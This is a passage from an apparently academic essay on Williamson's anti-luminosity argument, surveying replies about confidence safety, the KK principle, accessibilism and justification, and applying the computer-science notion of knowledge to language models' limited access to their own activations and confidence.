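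Berker also compares the mind to a warning light that turns red when a room gets too hot. No physical light changes colour instantaneously at the exact temperature, but we could build one that we could sensibly rely on. If we call that light reliable, it seems arbitrary to ask more of a human mind. Williamson could say that the light is reliable a few seconds before the critical moment and unreliable at that moment, but Berker sees no reason to say so when the light is good enough for our purposes throughout. The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because people can be right to install the light and rely on it every day without knowing from a faint reddish glow that the temperature has just passed the limit.

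### Henrietta and the barns

Srinivasan offers her opponents a better example than Henry. Henrietta watches full glasses drain, and needs 80 percent confidence to believe that a glass is at least half empty. Her confidence stays near zero until the glass is almost half empty, climbs steeply to 80 percent when it is exactly half empty, and reaches 100 percent soon afterwards. She never believes that a glass is at least half empty when it isn't. All her beliefs satisfy belief safety, but the one she has when the glass is exactly half empty violates confidence safety. If that belief is knowledge, confidence safety is too strong a requirement for knowledge.

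Srinivasan argues that Henrietta does not know the glass is half empty. An instant earlier, it was slightly less than half empty, and she was already 79 percent confident that it was half empty. Although she reliably avoids a false belief, she always comes very close to having one. Someone that confident has some tendency to treat the claim as true when deciding what to do. Goldstein and Waxman (2021), in *Losing confidence in luminosity*, make this connection exact by defining a person's confidence in a claim as the objective chance that she will rely on it in practical reasoning. By that definition, Henrietta has a 79 percent chance of relying on a falsehood just before she supposedly comes to know that the glass is half empty.

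Srinivasan finds the case of Mirra and the receding barns the most compelling. Mirra believes that the front row of buildings is a row of barns and almost believes the same of the fakes behind it. The case adapts a familiar example, in which nearby fakes prevent someone from knowing that they are looking at a real barn, so that the threat to knowledge comes from a near-belief. But Mirra's two opinions concern different rows, and a critic could say that being nearly wrong about one row does not stop her from knowing about the other. Henrietta's case avoids this objection because her confidence always concerns the same glass, but it is less obvious that she lacks knowledge. The examples make confidence safety plausible, but they would not persuade someone who is sure that Henrietta knows.

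Srinivasan has a good answer to the charge of scepticism. Even Henry, a very poor judge, can know plenty under confidence safety. If "slightly lower" covers a difference of two percentage points, he can know that a glass is at least half full once it is 52 percent full. The requirement rules out knowledge only close to the boundary. She adds that her critics are the ones who expect perfection, because luminosity requires a person to be able to know right up to the boundary, and we have no reason to expect that of ourselves.

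She allows an exception for a creature whose confidence drops sharply at the exact point where it stops feeling cold. The drop could be partial, with confidence also declining gradually before and after that point. Weatherson's Mr Davis may be such a creature. Weatherson denies that Mr Davis must be almost as confident a millisecond after he stops feeling cold, because his belief that he feels cold is identical with the feeling and ends with it.

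### Different conditions, different grounds

Duncan accepts that feeling cold, being in pain and experiencing redness are not luminous, but he denies that Williamson's argument extends to every interesting condition. When a person thinks "I feel cold", she classifies her experience under a general concept, and she can get this wrong. But she can also attend to the experience and think "I feel thus", where "thus" picks out exactly the quality she is aware of. Duncan, following David Chalmers and Brie Gertler, holds that the experience is then literally part of the concept. Such a concept lasts only as long as the experience.

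Call the concept F. The woman cannot falsely believe that she feels F, because she can have the concept only while she feels F, and she cannot form the belief without it. Applied to this condition, the margin-for-error premise is that if she knows that she feels F, then she still feels F a millisecond later. Duncan says that this is false, because the feeling may have changed by then even though her belief was perfectly reliable.

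Barz, in *Luminosity Guaranteed*, uses the same kind of concept to argue that luminosity survives even if knowledge requires confidence safety. He compares the concept to quotation marks, because the thought contains the feeling it is about, just as the expression "'tree'" contains the word it refers to. Once the feeling has gone, Mr Davis can no longer think the thought, so he cannot be 79.99 percent confident of it. He can still think "I feel that", meaning the feeling he had a moment ago, and be almost as confident of this false claim. Barz replies that this is a considerably different thought because it presents the feeling in another way, much as "the morning star" and "the evening star" present the same planet differently. He allows readers who doubt that such concepts exist to treat his conclusion as conditional on their existence.

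The knowledge that this defence preserves may be worth very little, a worry Barz himself raises by asking whether the victory is Pyrrhic. A man who puts his hand on top of his head and says "I am this tall" cannot be wrong, but he has not learned his height. Barz and Duncan both answer that feelings are different, because nobody can have a feeling without some grasp of what it is like. Duncan adds that the woman's knowledge rules out many possibilities, such as that she feels hot. She can also reason from "I feel F" and "F is a feeling of cold" to "I feel cold". But he admits that she applies the concept of cold only fairly reliably. Near the boundary she may be unable to know whether F is a feeling of cold, which is the ignorance Williamson described. She can always know how she feels only in a sense that leaves open what kind of feeling it is.

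Jenkins (2018), in *Luminosity in the stream of consciousness*, looks for luminosity among mental events and processes. He grants Williamson's conclusion about states such as feeling cold, which a person can gradually leave. He says that judging something to be true is different because it is a conscious act and things are noticeably different for a person once it is over, so no series of imperceptible steps leads from judging to not judging. A margin-for-error premise would therefore be as implausible for judging as the claim that someone can know she is seeing a flash of light only if she still sees it a moment later.

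Jenkins also tries to rebuild the anti-luminosity argument against his own view. Suppose someone repeatedly judges a claim to be true, but over time slides into merely saying the words to herself. At some point she might wrongly think she is still judging. Jenkins replies that if she consciously accepts the claim, takes herself to be judging it true, and everything seems to her as it does when she judges, then we have no grounds to deny that she is judging, even if she forms no lasting belief. He borrows an example from Christopher Peacocke, in which a woman sincerely judges that foreign degrees are as good as her own country's, but her hiring decisions show that she does not believe it.

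This defence relies on the contested idea that taking oneself to be judging helps make it true that one is, which is another constitutive link. It also allows people less self-knowledge than they might hope for, since the woman in Peacocke's example could always know what she was judging and still be quite wrong about what she believed.

In *Disjunctive Luminosity*, Johnson defends the luminosity of ordinary feelings without assuming that beliefs about them are always true. A person may still believe that she feels cold just after she has stopped, and may be unable to tell the difference. Johnson denies that this error threatens her earlier knowledge, because the two beliefs have different bases. When she really feels cold, the feeling itself warrants her belief. Similarly, if someone asks why she thinks she is in pain, the natural answer is that she is in pain. A false belief cannot have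 that basis. It is more like the mistake of a nervous patient who believes he is in pain before the dentist's drill has touched his tooth.

Johnson accepts that knowledge requires safety, but only from errors made on the same basis. The margin-for-error premise then loses its support, because the nearby false belief has another basis or none. This commits him to disjunctivism, the view that one belief can have much better support than another even though the believer cannot tell them apart. Srinivasan regards the appeal to different bases as an easy but unconvincing way to save luminosity. Johnson also notes that if knowing something is a mental state, as Williamson believes, and our mental states are luminous, then whoever knows something is in a position to know that they know it. Many philosophers reject that principle, including Weatherson, even though he defends luminous feelings.

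### Where the two sides part

How much Williamson has to prove depends on whether a feeling and the belief about it are distinct. If they are, he can establish his premise from belief safety and a modest assumption about human dispositions, without confidence safety. If a constitutive link rules out false beliefs about one's feelings, he needs confidence safety. Much then depends on whether Henrietta knows that the glass is half empty at the exact moment it becomes half empty, which philosophers dispute even when they agree on all the other facts of her case.

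Some defenders go further and deny that self-knowledge has to meet the usual standards for knowledge. Sydney Shoemaker, Crispin Wright and others treat it as a conceptual truth that we are in a position to know our own feelings. On this view, knowing that one feels cold is not a cognitive achievement that someone could fail at, so reliability tests drawn from examples about barns and glasses do not apply. Srinivasan acknowledges that a defender could then accept confidence safety for knowledge of the outside world but reject it for knowledge of feelings. But Williamson counts something as knowledge only if it is an achievement, so she suspects that the disagreement is largely about the word "knowledge". Defenders can keep luminosity if they change what they mean by knowledge, but in one sense that concedes Williamson's main point.

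The constitutive defence also needs a separate argument for each condition. Berker thinks it is plausible for rationality, because many philosophers find it hard to see how someone could reflect perfectly and still be wrong about what it is rational for her to believe. Weatherson finds it implausible for knowing where to buy the best Guinness. Nobody proposes it for the temperature outdoors, where Berker accepts that Williamson's argument succeeds.

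## The view that a system knows its own local state by definition

Computer science has a definition of knowledge that makes a large class of conditions luminous at once, whereas defenders of constitutive links have to argue for each condition separately. The definition is used by game theorists and by researchers who study distributed systems, in which several computers each hold part of the information about the whole. Joseph Halpern and Ronald Fagin set out the underlying framework in 1989 and developed it with Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi in the textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge* (1995).

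A system's local state is all the information it has at a given moment. A situation is compatible with that state if the system would be in exactly the same state there. The definition is then:

A system knows a claim if and only if the claim is true in every situation compatible with its local state.

Suppose a thermostat's local state is a temperature reading that is always accurate to within one degree. When the reading is 20, the thermostat knows that the room is warmer than 18 degrees, because it never shows 20 when the room is 18 degrees or colder. It doesn't know that the room is warmer than 20 degrees. "Knows" is a technical term here and doesn't imply thought or awareness.

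The thermostat also knows that its reading is 20. More generally, suppose that a condition is fixed by the local state, meaning that it never holds in one situation and fails in another where the local state is the same. The proof that such a condition is luminous takes two lines:

1. Suppose the condition holds while the system is in local state s.
2. In every situation compatible with s, the local state is also s, so the condition holds there too, and by the definition the system knows that it holds.

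If a language model's local state includes all its activations, the model therefore knows every one of them to the last digit.

The margin-for-error premise is false for knowledge in this sense. Suppose a system stores a number that falls gradually past 100. When the number is exactly 100, the system knows that the number is at least 100, even though it will be 99.99 a moment later. Williamson's safety requirements cover that later moment because it is a very similar case, but this definition covers only cases in which the system's local state is identical.

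### A robot that tastes coffee

The definition seems to conflict with experience. If two cups of coffee taste the same whenever they put the taster in the same state, tasting the same should be transitive, so if A tastes the same as B, and B the same as C, A should taste the same as C. But nobody can taste the difference that one grain of sugar makes, even though anyone can tell a cup with 1,000 grains from a cup with none.

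Halpern (2018), in *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, resolves the conflict by separating an agent's state from its reports. He imagines a robot whose sweetness sensor reads 0 for 0 to 9 grains of sugar, 1 for 10 to 19, and so on. The sensor can be off by up to 4 grains in either direction, so the same cup can produce two neighbouring readings. The robot therefore reports that two cups are equally sweet whenever their readings differ by at most one.

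By this rule, the robot reports that a cup with 5 grains is as sweet as one with 15, and that a cup with 15 is as sweet as one with 25, but that the cups with 5 and 25 differ. The robot's readings for the three cups are 0, 1 and 2. Its reports are not transitive, even though having the same reading is a transitive relation. So if people's reports about their perceptions aren't transitive, that doesn't show that the perceptions themselves lack transitivity.

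Halpern uses the robot against an assumption in Williamson's work on vagueness. Williamson assumes that someone who looks at a crowd without knowing its size knows that, whatever the true number of people is, they cannot rule out the number one below it. The equivalent assumption can fail for the robot. Its sensor can read 2 when the cup holds 16 grains, but not when it holds 15. So if the cup holds 16 and the sensor reads 2, a robot that knows how its sensor works can rule out 15. The example requires the sensor's error to have a sharp upper limit, which is rare in real instruments.

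A margin reappears in Halpern's model between the facts and the reports. Suppose a man is tall if he is at least 180 centimetres, and an observer's estimate of his height is always within 2 centimetres of the truth. The observer calls him tall only when the estimate rules out his being shorter than 180, so the estimate must be at least 182. If the man's true height is 184 or more, the observer will always call him tall. Between 180 and 184 he is tall, but whether the observer says so depends on the estimate. Halpern proves that for cases like this his model gives the same results as Williamson's, in which a man is clearly tall only if he would still be tall at any height within a fixed distance of his own.

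An observer can know its own estimate exactly and still be unreliable about the thing it estimates. The same could happen within a single system if the part that produces reports received only an estimate of another part's state.

Halpern acknowledges that his logic assumes perfect introspection, which he calls a strong requirement, although little of his treatment of vagueness depends on it. In his models, an agent that reports something also reports that it does so. This is a property of the models, so it is not evidence about actual robots or people.

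### Knowing that one knows

In the computer-science sense of knowledge, what a system knows depends only on its local state. The two-line proof therefore applies to knowledge itself, so a system that knows something knows that it knows it, and a system that doesn't know something knows that it doesn't.

The KK principle says that someone who knows something also knows that they know it. Jaakko Hintikka argued for it in 1962, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*. Many philosophers now prefer a weaker version, on which someone who knows something is in a position to know that they know it. This amounts to the claim that knowing is luminous, which Robert Stalnaker defends in *Luminosity and the KK Thesis* (2015).

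Stalnaker's defence models knowledge as carrying information. Cariani, in *Knowledge and Conditionals*, a review of Stalnaker's 2019 book of that name, describes a version that applies to both people and thermostats. When conditions are normal, the agent's state matches its surroundings, and the agent knows whatever follows from the surroundings that normally go with that state. Unlike the computer-science definition, this one makes knowledge depend on normal conditions as well as the local state. Stalnaker therefore accepts the KK principle but denies that people who lack knowledge always know that they lack it. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock does not know the time, and may not realize it.

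Stalnaker also criticizes an argument against the KK principle that he attributes to Williamson. Suppose a thermometer is accurate to within 2 degrees and reads 20, so its user knows the temperature is at least 18. The argument assumes she also knows a margin principle: if she knows the temperature is at least 18, then it is a little higher, say at least 18.1. She could then work out that it is at least 18.1. But for all she knows it is exactly 18, so he concludes that she cannot know the margin principle.

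*Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and Skepticism*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, disputes Williamson's argument against the KK principle, which says that if you know something, you know that you know it. In Williamson's example, the short-sighted Mr Magoo looks at a tree that is 666 inches tall. Magoo knows that his eyesight is too poor to rule out a height only one inch from the true one. Williamson concludes that Magoo knows a margin principle for every number n, which says that if he knows the tree is not n inches tall, then it is not n+1 inches tall. Magoo can see that the tree is not 0 inches tall, and by the KK principle he knows that he knows this, so he can infer that it is not 1 inch tall. After 666 such steps he has ruled out the tree's actual height. Williamson blames the KK principle. The reviewer instead denies that Magoo knows the margin principle for every height,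 since the reasoning eventually reaches heights that his blurred view leaves open.

*Knowledge from Probability* (Goodman and Salow 2021) defines Stalnaker's and Williamson's conceptions of knowledge in a single framework and illustrates the difference with a fair coin that someone will flip until it lands heads. The chance that this will happen within seven flips is just over 99 percent. Suppose that 99 percent is enough for an onlooker to believe it, and that the coin will land heads on the third flip. On Stalnaker's conception, the onlooker knows beforehand that it will land heads by the seventh flip. She would know the same in every situation she cannot rule out, so she knows that she knows it. On Williamson's, she has to leave a margin around the actual outcome, so she knows only that it will land heads by the ninth flip. For all she knows, the first heads will come on the ninth flip,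 in which case she would know only that it will come by the fifteenth. She therefore doesn't know that she knows it will come by the ninth. Goodman and Salow stay neutral between the two conceptions because their own results hold on either.

### Information that a system cannot use

In *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, Williamson grants that a person's state trivially carries the information that the person is in it, but he holds that "the mere internality of one's states has no epistemological significance." Suppose that a perfectly reliable mechanism forms a perfect image of a clock face in someone's brain. Her state then carries exact information about where the hand points, but she still has to read the time from the image. Similarly, a person's total state carries exact information about their blood pressure, but people still need a device to measure it.

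He also argues that the information account implies self-knowledge that is far too fine-grained. Suppose someone looks from a distance at an unmarked dial with a single hand. If moving the hand slightly never changed her state, it could go all the way round in slight movements without changing her state, and she would learn nothing by looking. Her state also can't change only at certain boundaries, because no point on an unmarked dial is a better candidate for a boundary than any other. So every position of the hand must put her in a different state, however close together the positions are, and on the information account she knows exactly which state she is in. This argument has less force against digital systems, which do have boundaries, like the one between 9 and 10 grains in the robot's sensor.

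Williamson also questions Stalnaker's route to the KK principle, which requires that whatever is normal is normally normal. He doubts this. For example, shortly after women won the vote, it was normal for women to vote, but it was not yet normal for that to be normal.

The gap between holding information and using it is widest in mathematics. If a computer stores the product of two very large primes, then by the computer-science definition it knows the primes, because the product determines them, even if it has no practical way to calculate them. Halpern calls this feature of the definition logical omniscience, and researchers have ways of weakening it.

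*Uncertainty About Evidence* (Bjorndahl and Özgün, 2019) develops a logic for agents who are certain what evidence they have but uncertain what it entails. In one example, someone points a measuring device at something and sees 11.1 in its window. She knows what the window shows, but she may not know how accurate the device is, or even what it measures. Bjorndahl and Özgün therefore distinguish what her evidence entails from what she knows it entails, which is generally much less.

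Luminosity in Williamson's sense requires that a subject in a given state can know it is in that state as soon as it considers the question. The two-line proof shows only that the system's local state contains the information. To apply the definition of knowledge to self-reports, we would have to ask what information is in the local state of the part that produces the report, and what that part can do with it.

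### What later tokens can draw on

An engineer who paused a language model mid-computation could copy every activation, but the computation that produces the model's report has access to much less. Suppose a model processes a sentence about bread, and twenty tokens later a user asks what it was thinking about. The answer can use information from the sentence only if that information reaches the later tokens.

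In a standard transformer, this information travels through attention, the part of each layer that draws on earlier positions. When layer 10 processes a later token, its attention uses vectors computed from layer 9's results at earlier tokens. These vectors may have fewer dimensions than the original activations and so leave some information out. Information from a later layer can reach an earlier layer only through the text the model generates. Apart from that route, a state that first appears in layer 40 of a 48-layer model can affect only layers 41 to 48 at later tokens, which leaves eight layers to turn it into a report.

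No layer comes after the last one, so the model uses its output only to compute scores for the next token. Once the software has drawn a token, only that token goes forward.

Suppose a researcher injects the direction for bread into the last layer's output at one token, and the software draws the same token it would have drawn anyway. Every activation at every later token is then the same as it would have been without the injection. The model's later local states are compatible both with an injection and with none, so even by the generous computer-science definition it doesn't know that one took place. No amount of training would enable a standard transformer to report it later. This limit doesn't depend on margins for error, since it applies to an injection of any strength that leaves the token unchanged.

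Without interference, the text and the model's weights determine the last layer's output, so it is not completely lost. By the computer-science definition, the model still knows that output at later tokens. But to report on it, the model would have to work it out again from what is still available. A design that included the last layer's output in the next input would remove this restriction.

### How much one answer can carry

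An activation vector can hold far more information than one answer can convey. Suppose a model's residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide and each number takes up 16 bits of memory:

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

A single token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. Writing out an arbitrary 65,536-bit vector would therefore take nearly 3,900 tokens, and that covers only one layer at one position. The 65,536 bits are an upper limit on the information in the vector, since many of the possible vectors may never occur in practice.

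One token therefore can't convey the whole state, but luminosity doesn't require that. Luminosity concerns one condition at a time, and a yes-or-no answer takes only one bit. One token is enough to answer whether the 812th number in the vector is positive, or whether the vector represents bread.

However, a model could not be ready to answer every such question. Each way of dividing the possible vectors into those where a condition holds and those where it doesn't gives a different condition, so there are 2 to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ conditions. Prompts of a million tokens can express only a tiny fraction of these, since they allow at most about 2^(17 million) different questions. Merlo points out that the definition of luminosity covers only what a subject is in a position to wonder about, so conditions that no prompt could express are not counterexamples. For the conditions that a prompt can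 express, the difficulty is getting the right bit from the activations to the token, not the size of the answer.

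## What accessibilists can still demand

Accessibilists don't claim that people can find out everything about their own states. They claim only that a person has access to whatever justifies her beliefs, but Williamson's argument threatens even this:

1. A condition can justify a person's beliefs only if, whenever it holds, she is in a position to know that it holds.
2. Any condition that meets this requirement is luminous.
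3. Almost no condition is luminous.
4. Therefore, almost no condition can justify anyone's beliefs.

If feeling cold isn't luminous, by the first premise it can't justify any belief. It can't even justify the woman's belief at dawn that the heating has failed, although she is freezing and can know that she feels cold. Only trivial conditions and a few curiosities could still justify beliefs, and very little follows from a trivial condition such as one's own existence. Anyone who thinks the woman's belief about the heating is justified has to reject the first premise or the third, and Williamson rejects the first.

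### The retreat to appearances

On Williamson's view, a person's evidence is everything she knows, including what she knows about the world around her. The traditional objection compares someone who sees a dagger with someone who hallucinates one and can't tell that she isn't seeing a dagger. If people must always be able to know what their evidence is, it seems that the first person's evidence must be something the two share, such as that there appears to be a dagger, rather than that she sees one. Smithies defends a version of this argument.

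Williamson replies that retreating to appearances fails because appearances aren't luminous either. An apparent dagger can fade as gradually as a feeling of cold, so at some moment there still seems to be a dagger, but the person can't know that there seems to be one. Retreating again, to the condition that one's evidence *appears* to include something, doesn't help, because a person can gradually leave that condition too. Berker includes it among Williamson's targets. Having two notions of rationality, one reserved for what is accessible, wouldn't help either, since the argument applies to both.

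This reply shows that neither seeing nor seeming is luminous, but to very different extents. The woman can know that she feels cold except when she is close to not feeling cold. Someone perfectly hallucinating a dagger can't tell that she isn't seeing one, however vivid or long-lasting the image is. Accessibilists could therefore look for a weaker kind of access that people have to appearances but not to whether they are seeing or hallucinating. Smithies reports that Williamson dismissed one such fallback as "a pointless compromise", so its defenders have to explain why the weaker access matters.

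Accessibilists who rely on appearances also have to answer an objection from Williamson that would apply even if appearances were luminous. Paul Boghossian holds that when someone sees a car coming, a conscious visual impression justifies her belief that it is coming. The impression must be distinct from the belief and from any tendency to believe, or the belief would in effect justify itself. In *Boghossian, Müller-Lyer, the Parrot, and the Nazi*, Williamson says he can't find such impressions in himself, only occasions when vision disposes him to believe something. He adds that a conscious step before every perceptual belief would be dangerously slow.

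### Justified belief instead of knowledge

The first premise treats access as knowledge, and an accessibilist could ask for less. Berker defines a weaker property, which he calls being lustrous:

A condition is lustrous if and only if, in every case where it holds, the subject is in a position to justifiably believe that it holds.

Williamson's argument doesn't carry over to this property, because justified beliefs can be false. Berker may be justified in believing that his copy of Williamson's book is on his desk at home, even if a burglar has just taken it. A safety requirement would rule this out, because the belief would have to be true in all similar cases, including the actual one. For justified belief, the margin-for-error premise would be that if the woman justifiably believes she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later. We have no reason to accept this, because her belief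 could be justified but false.

In the earlier example, the woman feels cold at 100 units or more but can know it only at 103 or above. At 101 units she may still be justified in believing it. Berker shows that Williamson's argument doesn't rule out that feeling cold is lustrous, but doesn't prove that it is. However, access that requires only justified belief can be mistaken, so at 99 units she may justifiably believe that she still has a reason she has just lost.

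An accessibilist might therefore also want people to be able to tell when a reason is missing. Smithies calls a condition strongly lustrous if the subject is always in a position to justifiably believe that it holds when it holds, and that it doesn't hold when it doesn't. He argues that this demand is too strong. Suppose the woman could justifiably believe that she feels cold when she doesn't. If feeling cold were strongly lustrous, she would also be in a position to justifiably believe that she doesn't feel cold, and so to justifiably believe a contradiction. Since that is implausible, justified beliefs about a strongly lustrous condition can't be false, and Berker's reason for exempting them from the safety requirement no longer applies.

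That alone doesn't show that such beliefs must be safe. To complete his case, Smithies uses the old puzzle of the speckled hen. Someone who experiences 3 speckles can justifiably believe that she does, but someone who experiences 48 speckles can't justifiably believe that she experiences exactly 48. Similarly, a person may experience the shade red-48 but be no better than chance at judging whether it is red-48 or red-49. If she guesses correctly, her belief matches her experience but isn't justified, because she would have believed the same thing without that experience. Smithies concludes that a justified belief must be sensitive to the evidence that justifies it. For a strongly lustrous condition, he says, that evidence is the condition itself. A belief that the condition holds must therefore be sensitive to whether it holds, which brings back the margin-for-error premise.

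### Having justification and being able to use it

Smithies finds that even this demand fails and defends accessible evidence in a different way. The defense relies on a common distinction, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the difference between having good reasons for a belief and basing the belief on them. A juror may have heard conclusive evidence of guilt and still convict because she dislikes the defendant's face. She has justification to believe the defendant is guilty, but her belief isn't justified because she doesn't base it on that evidence.

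Smithies makes a similar distinction for knowledge. A person is in an "epistemic position" to know something if she has the justification that knowing it requires and it is true in every case where her evidence is much the same. To be in a "doxastic position" to know it, she must also be able to use that justification to form a reliable enough belief. The experience of red-48 itself gives a person justification to believe that she is having it, but she can't use this justification because her judgement is too coarse.

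Williamson's argument needs a series in which each case is close to the next, and Smithies points out that two cases can be close either because the subject is similarly confident in both or because her evidence supports the same claims to a similar degree. The woman's confidence is almost the same in the last millisecond when she feels cold and the first when she doesn't, so these cases are close in the first sense. But if her feeling cold is itself her evidence that she feels cold, she has that evidence in only one of them, so they aren't close in the second sense. The gradual series therefore shows that she can't always form a reliable belief that she feels cold, but not that she ever lacks justification for that belief while she feels cold.

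This is a good defence, but it proves less than an accessibilist might want. The woman's feelings at 100 units and at 99.99 are almost identical, so it seems odd that her evidence should differ radically between them. Her evidence differs that much only if feeling cold provides its own justification, as Smithies believes. He says he aims only to show that Williamson has not refuted this kind of access. The access is also of limited use to the woman, since she can concentrate as hard as possible and still not know. In Williamson's sense, she is then not in a position to know. Smithies accepts that he is describing an ideal that ignores the limits of particular people, so an accessibilist who wanted reasons that people can actually follow gets only part of what she wanted.

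This defence also needs a limit. Otherwise, someone could say that a person hallucinating a dagger has evidence that she is hallucinating and merely can't use it. Whether she sees a dagger would then be as accessible to her as whether she seems to see one, and the traditional argument for appearances would fail. Smithies replies that this would rule out justified false beliefs. Whenever people weren't in a position to know something, they would have justification to believe that they weren't, and that justification would undermine their original belief. No one is in a position to know a falsehood, so every false belief would be unjustified, including those of someone in a perfect hallucination. Smithies finds this very hard to accept.

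### Justification as ignorance

Rosenkranz (2022), in *Précis of Justification as Ignorance*, takes a different approach and defines justification in a way that is meant to make it luminous. His formula is:

JP if and only if ¬K¬KP

Here JP means that a person has justification to believe P, K means "is in a position to know that", and ¬ means "not". In words, someone has justification to believe P if and only if she is not in a position to know that she is not in a position to know P.

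Rosenkranz imagines twins in two deserts. One sees water beyond the dunes, while the other sees a mirage that looks exactly the same. Only the first can know there is water, but neither can rule out that she is in a position to know it, so both have justification to believe it. The formula gives a different result for a lottery ticket. Before the draw, a buyer can work out that she isn't in a position to know her ticket will lose, so she has no justification to believe it will, however likely that is. The account is meant for somewhat idealized subjects, since a person in a coma can't rule out anything.

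An example from Smith's *Is ~K~KP a Luminous Condition?* shows how the definition blocks Williamson's argument. A shopper has left his car in a car park and has good reason to believe that it is still there. He then sees a car approaching and gradually makes out its colour, make, bumper stickers and finally number plate, all of which look like his own car's. By the time it passes him, he can know that he is not in a position to know that his car is where he left it. According to the definition, he has then lost his justification for believing that it is there.

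Suppose that the shopper does the best he can throughout to decide whether he has justification. Consider the first moment when he lacks it:

1. By the formula, he is now in a position to know that he is in no position to know where his car is.
2. Since he is doing his best, he does know this, and so he believes it.
3. A rational person who believes this doesn't also believe that he can't know it, which is what having justification amounts to on this account.
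4. So he doesn't falsely believe that he has justification, and the same is true in every similar case where he lacks it and does his best.

Belief safety therefore gives no reason to deny that he knew he had justification a moment earlier.

Smith accepts this reasoning but objects that it only stops the shopper from believing he has justification when he doesn't. He might still have justification without believing that he does. Suppose he stops believing it at exactly the moment it stops being true. The car looked almost the same a moment earlier, so he could easily have stopped believing it then, while he still had justification. In that case he wouldn't have known that he had it. If such a case is possible while he is doing his best, having justification isn't luminous. Smith also points out that the four steps work equally well for the condition of not being in a position to know something,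 which Rosenkranz agrees isn't luminous. Blocking the usual argument is therefore weak evidence that a condition is luminous.

In his published replies, Rosenkranz says that Smith's premise assumes what it is meant to prove. If having justification is luminous, a shopper who has it and does his best will believe that he has it, so anyone who has it but doesn't believe so has done slightly less than his best. Rosenkranz allows that this could easily happen. His position is consistent, but it makes success part of what doing one's best means. A shopper who looks just as carefully but gives up a moment too soon counts as having fallen short. Rosenkranz concludes only that, if luminosity fails here, the failure isn't obvious.

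Even if Rosenkranz is right, accessibilists gain less than they might hope, and he describes the result as "internalism without the internal". On his account, the fact that a person has justification is luminous, but what gives her the justification may stay hidden. The first twin has it because there is water for her to see, and the second because she can't recognize that she is seeing a mirage, but neither can tell which case is hers. Both also have to use their eyes to find out whether they have justification, whereas accessibilists hold that reflection alone is enough.

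### Knowing enough about one's state

Merlo accepts that feelings aren't luminous and asks how much self-knowledge is left. When the woman is near the boundary between feeling cold and not feeling cold, she might sensibly suspend judgement. She would then not know whether she feels cold, but she wouldn't believe anything false, so Williamson's argument doesn't show that people are ever wrong about their feelings.

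The argument also doesn't show that any part of her mental life is hidden from her. When she can't know that she feels cold, she may still be able to know that she feels barely cold, which is a good answer to how cold she feels. Merlo compares her to the owner of a very good weather station. When the wind is blowing at 12.43 miles per hour, the owner can know that the speed is between 12.3 and 12.5 but not that it is exactly 12.43. No aspect of the weather is hidden from him, although some precise facts about it are. Similarly, a person might always know something satisfactory about every aspect of her mind, even though what she knows changes from moment to moment. Merlo doesn't argue that people do have this knowledge, only that Williamson's argument allows it.

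In a footnote, Merlo suggests that an account of justification could use this idea by making what a person ought to believe depend only on facts that would give her satisfactory knowledge of her mind, and not on finer details. But a gradual series also creates a problem for this proposal. Suppose that a description is satisfactory if it covers a range of 4 units. Someone at 99 units and someone at 101 both feel between 98 and 102 units of cold, so if this description fixes what they ought to believe, they ought to believe the same things. The same reasoning applies to 101 and 103 units, and repeating it implies that even a person who is freezing ought to believe the same things. To avoid this result, the account needs fixed ranges with boundaries between them, and near each boundary a person may again be unable to know which side she is on.

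### Four demands and a medical answer

Accessibilists who still want access to be a kind of knowledge can ask for it in four strengths, starting with the strongest:

1. Access in every case: whenever the justifying condition holds, the subject is in a position to know that it does.
2. Access away from boundaries: the subject is in a position to know this whenever the condition holds by a comfortable margin.
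3. Access in most cases: the subject is in a position to know this in most of the cases that actually arise.
4. Access on suitable prompting: the subject can usually come to know this if someone asks the right question or gives some help.

Williamson's argument, if sound, refutes only the first. In a passage from his book, quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Williamson, Knowledge and Its Limits*, he grants that much is in fact accessible to our knowledge and denies only that it is inherently accessible.

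The second demand needs careful wording, as Merlo's discussion of three versions shows. John Hawthorne's version requires access whenever a condition determinately holds. But a condition with a sharp boundary determinately holds whenever it holds, so for such conditions this version is equivalent to the first demand. Earl Conee's version requires access in exemplary cases, but every case of a maximally specific condition is exemplary, including those right next to its boundary. Keith DeRose's version requires access when a condition isn't even close to failing. If "close" depends on how reliable the subject's confidence is, this version amounts to little more than the claim that reliable confidence is knowledge. The margin therefore has to be a distance that can be stated independently of what the subject knows, and the condition has to be broad enough to have cases that far inside its boundary.

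Suppose someone asks a language model whether a patient on the blood thinner warfarin can safely take ibuprofen, and the model answers "no". Suppose also that this answer is justified if and only if the model's confidence in it is above 90 percent, and that whenever the model judges its confidence to be above 90 percent, it could easily have made the same judgement with its confidence up to 2 percentage points lower.

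Under the first demand, the model must be in a position to know that it has passed the 90 percent threshold even when its confidence is 90.01 percent. It can't be, because it could easily have made the same judgment at 89 percent. An accessibilist who insists on this demand has to say that passing the threshold never justifies an answer, even when the model's confidence is 99.9 percent. Under the second demand, the model only has to be able to know that it has passed the threshold when its confidence is above, say, 92 percent, and Williamson's argument doesn't rule this out.

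The model can meet the second demand and still fail the third, because the third also depends on the questions people ask it. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers with more than 90 percent confidence. If its confidence is above 92 percent for 950 of them, it may be able to know in 95 percent of cases that it has passed the 90 percent threshold. If its confidence is between 90 and 92 percent for 600 of them, it can know this in at most 40 percent of cases, although its judgement is no worse.

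The fourth demand allows for a model that says "yes" whenever someone asks if it is sure, but gives an accurate figure when asked for a percentage. The help can't supply the answer, though. If software prints "confidence: 94 percent" in the prompt and the model repeats it, the model has read the figure rather than found it by anything like reflection. A follow-up question can also lead the model to reconsider its answer and become less confident, and its report may then describe its new confidence rather than its original confidence.

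Raising the threshold would not make the justification luminous. If an answer needed more than 92 percent confidence to be justified, a model whose confidence was between 92 and 94 percent couldn't know that it had passed the new threshold. But a justification doesn't have to be luminous for a model to report it. Experiments have to show how well real models judge their own confidence, but in at least 19 cases out of 20, a model like the one with 950 answers above 92 percent could correctly report that its answer was justified.

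## Whether the argument carries over to language models

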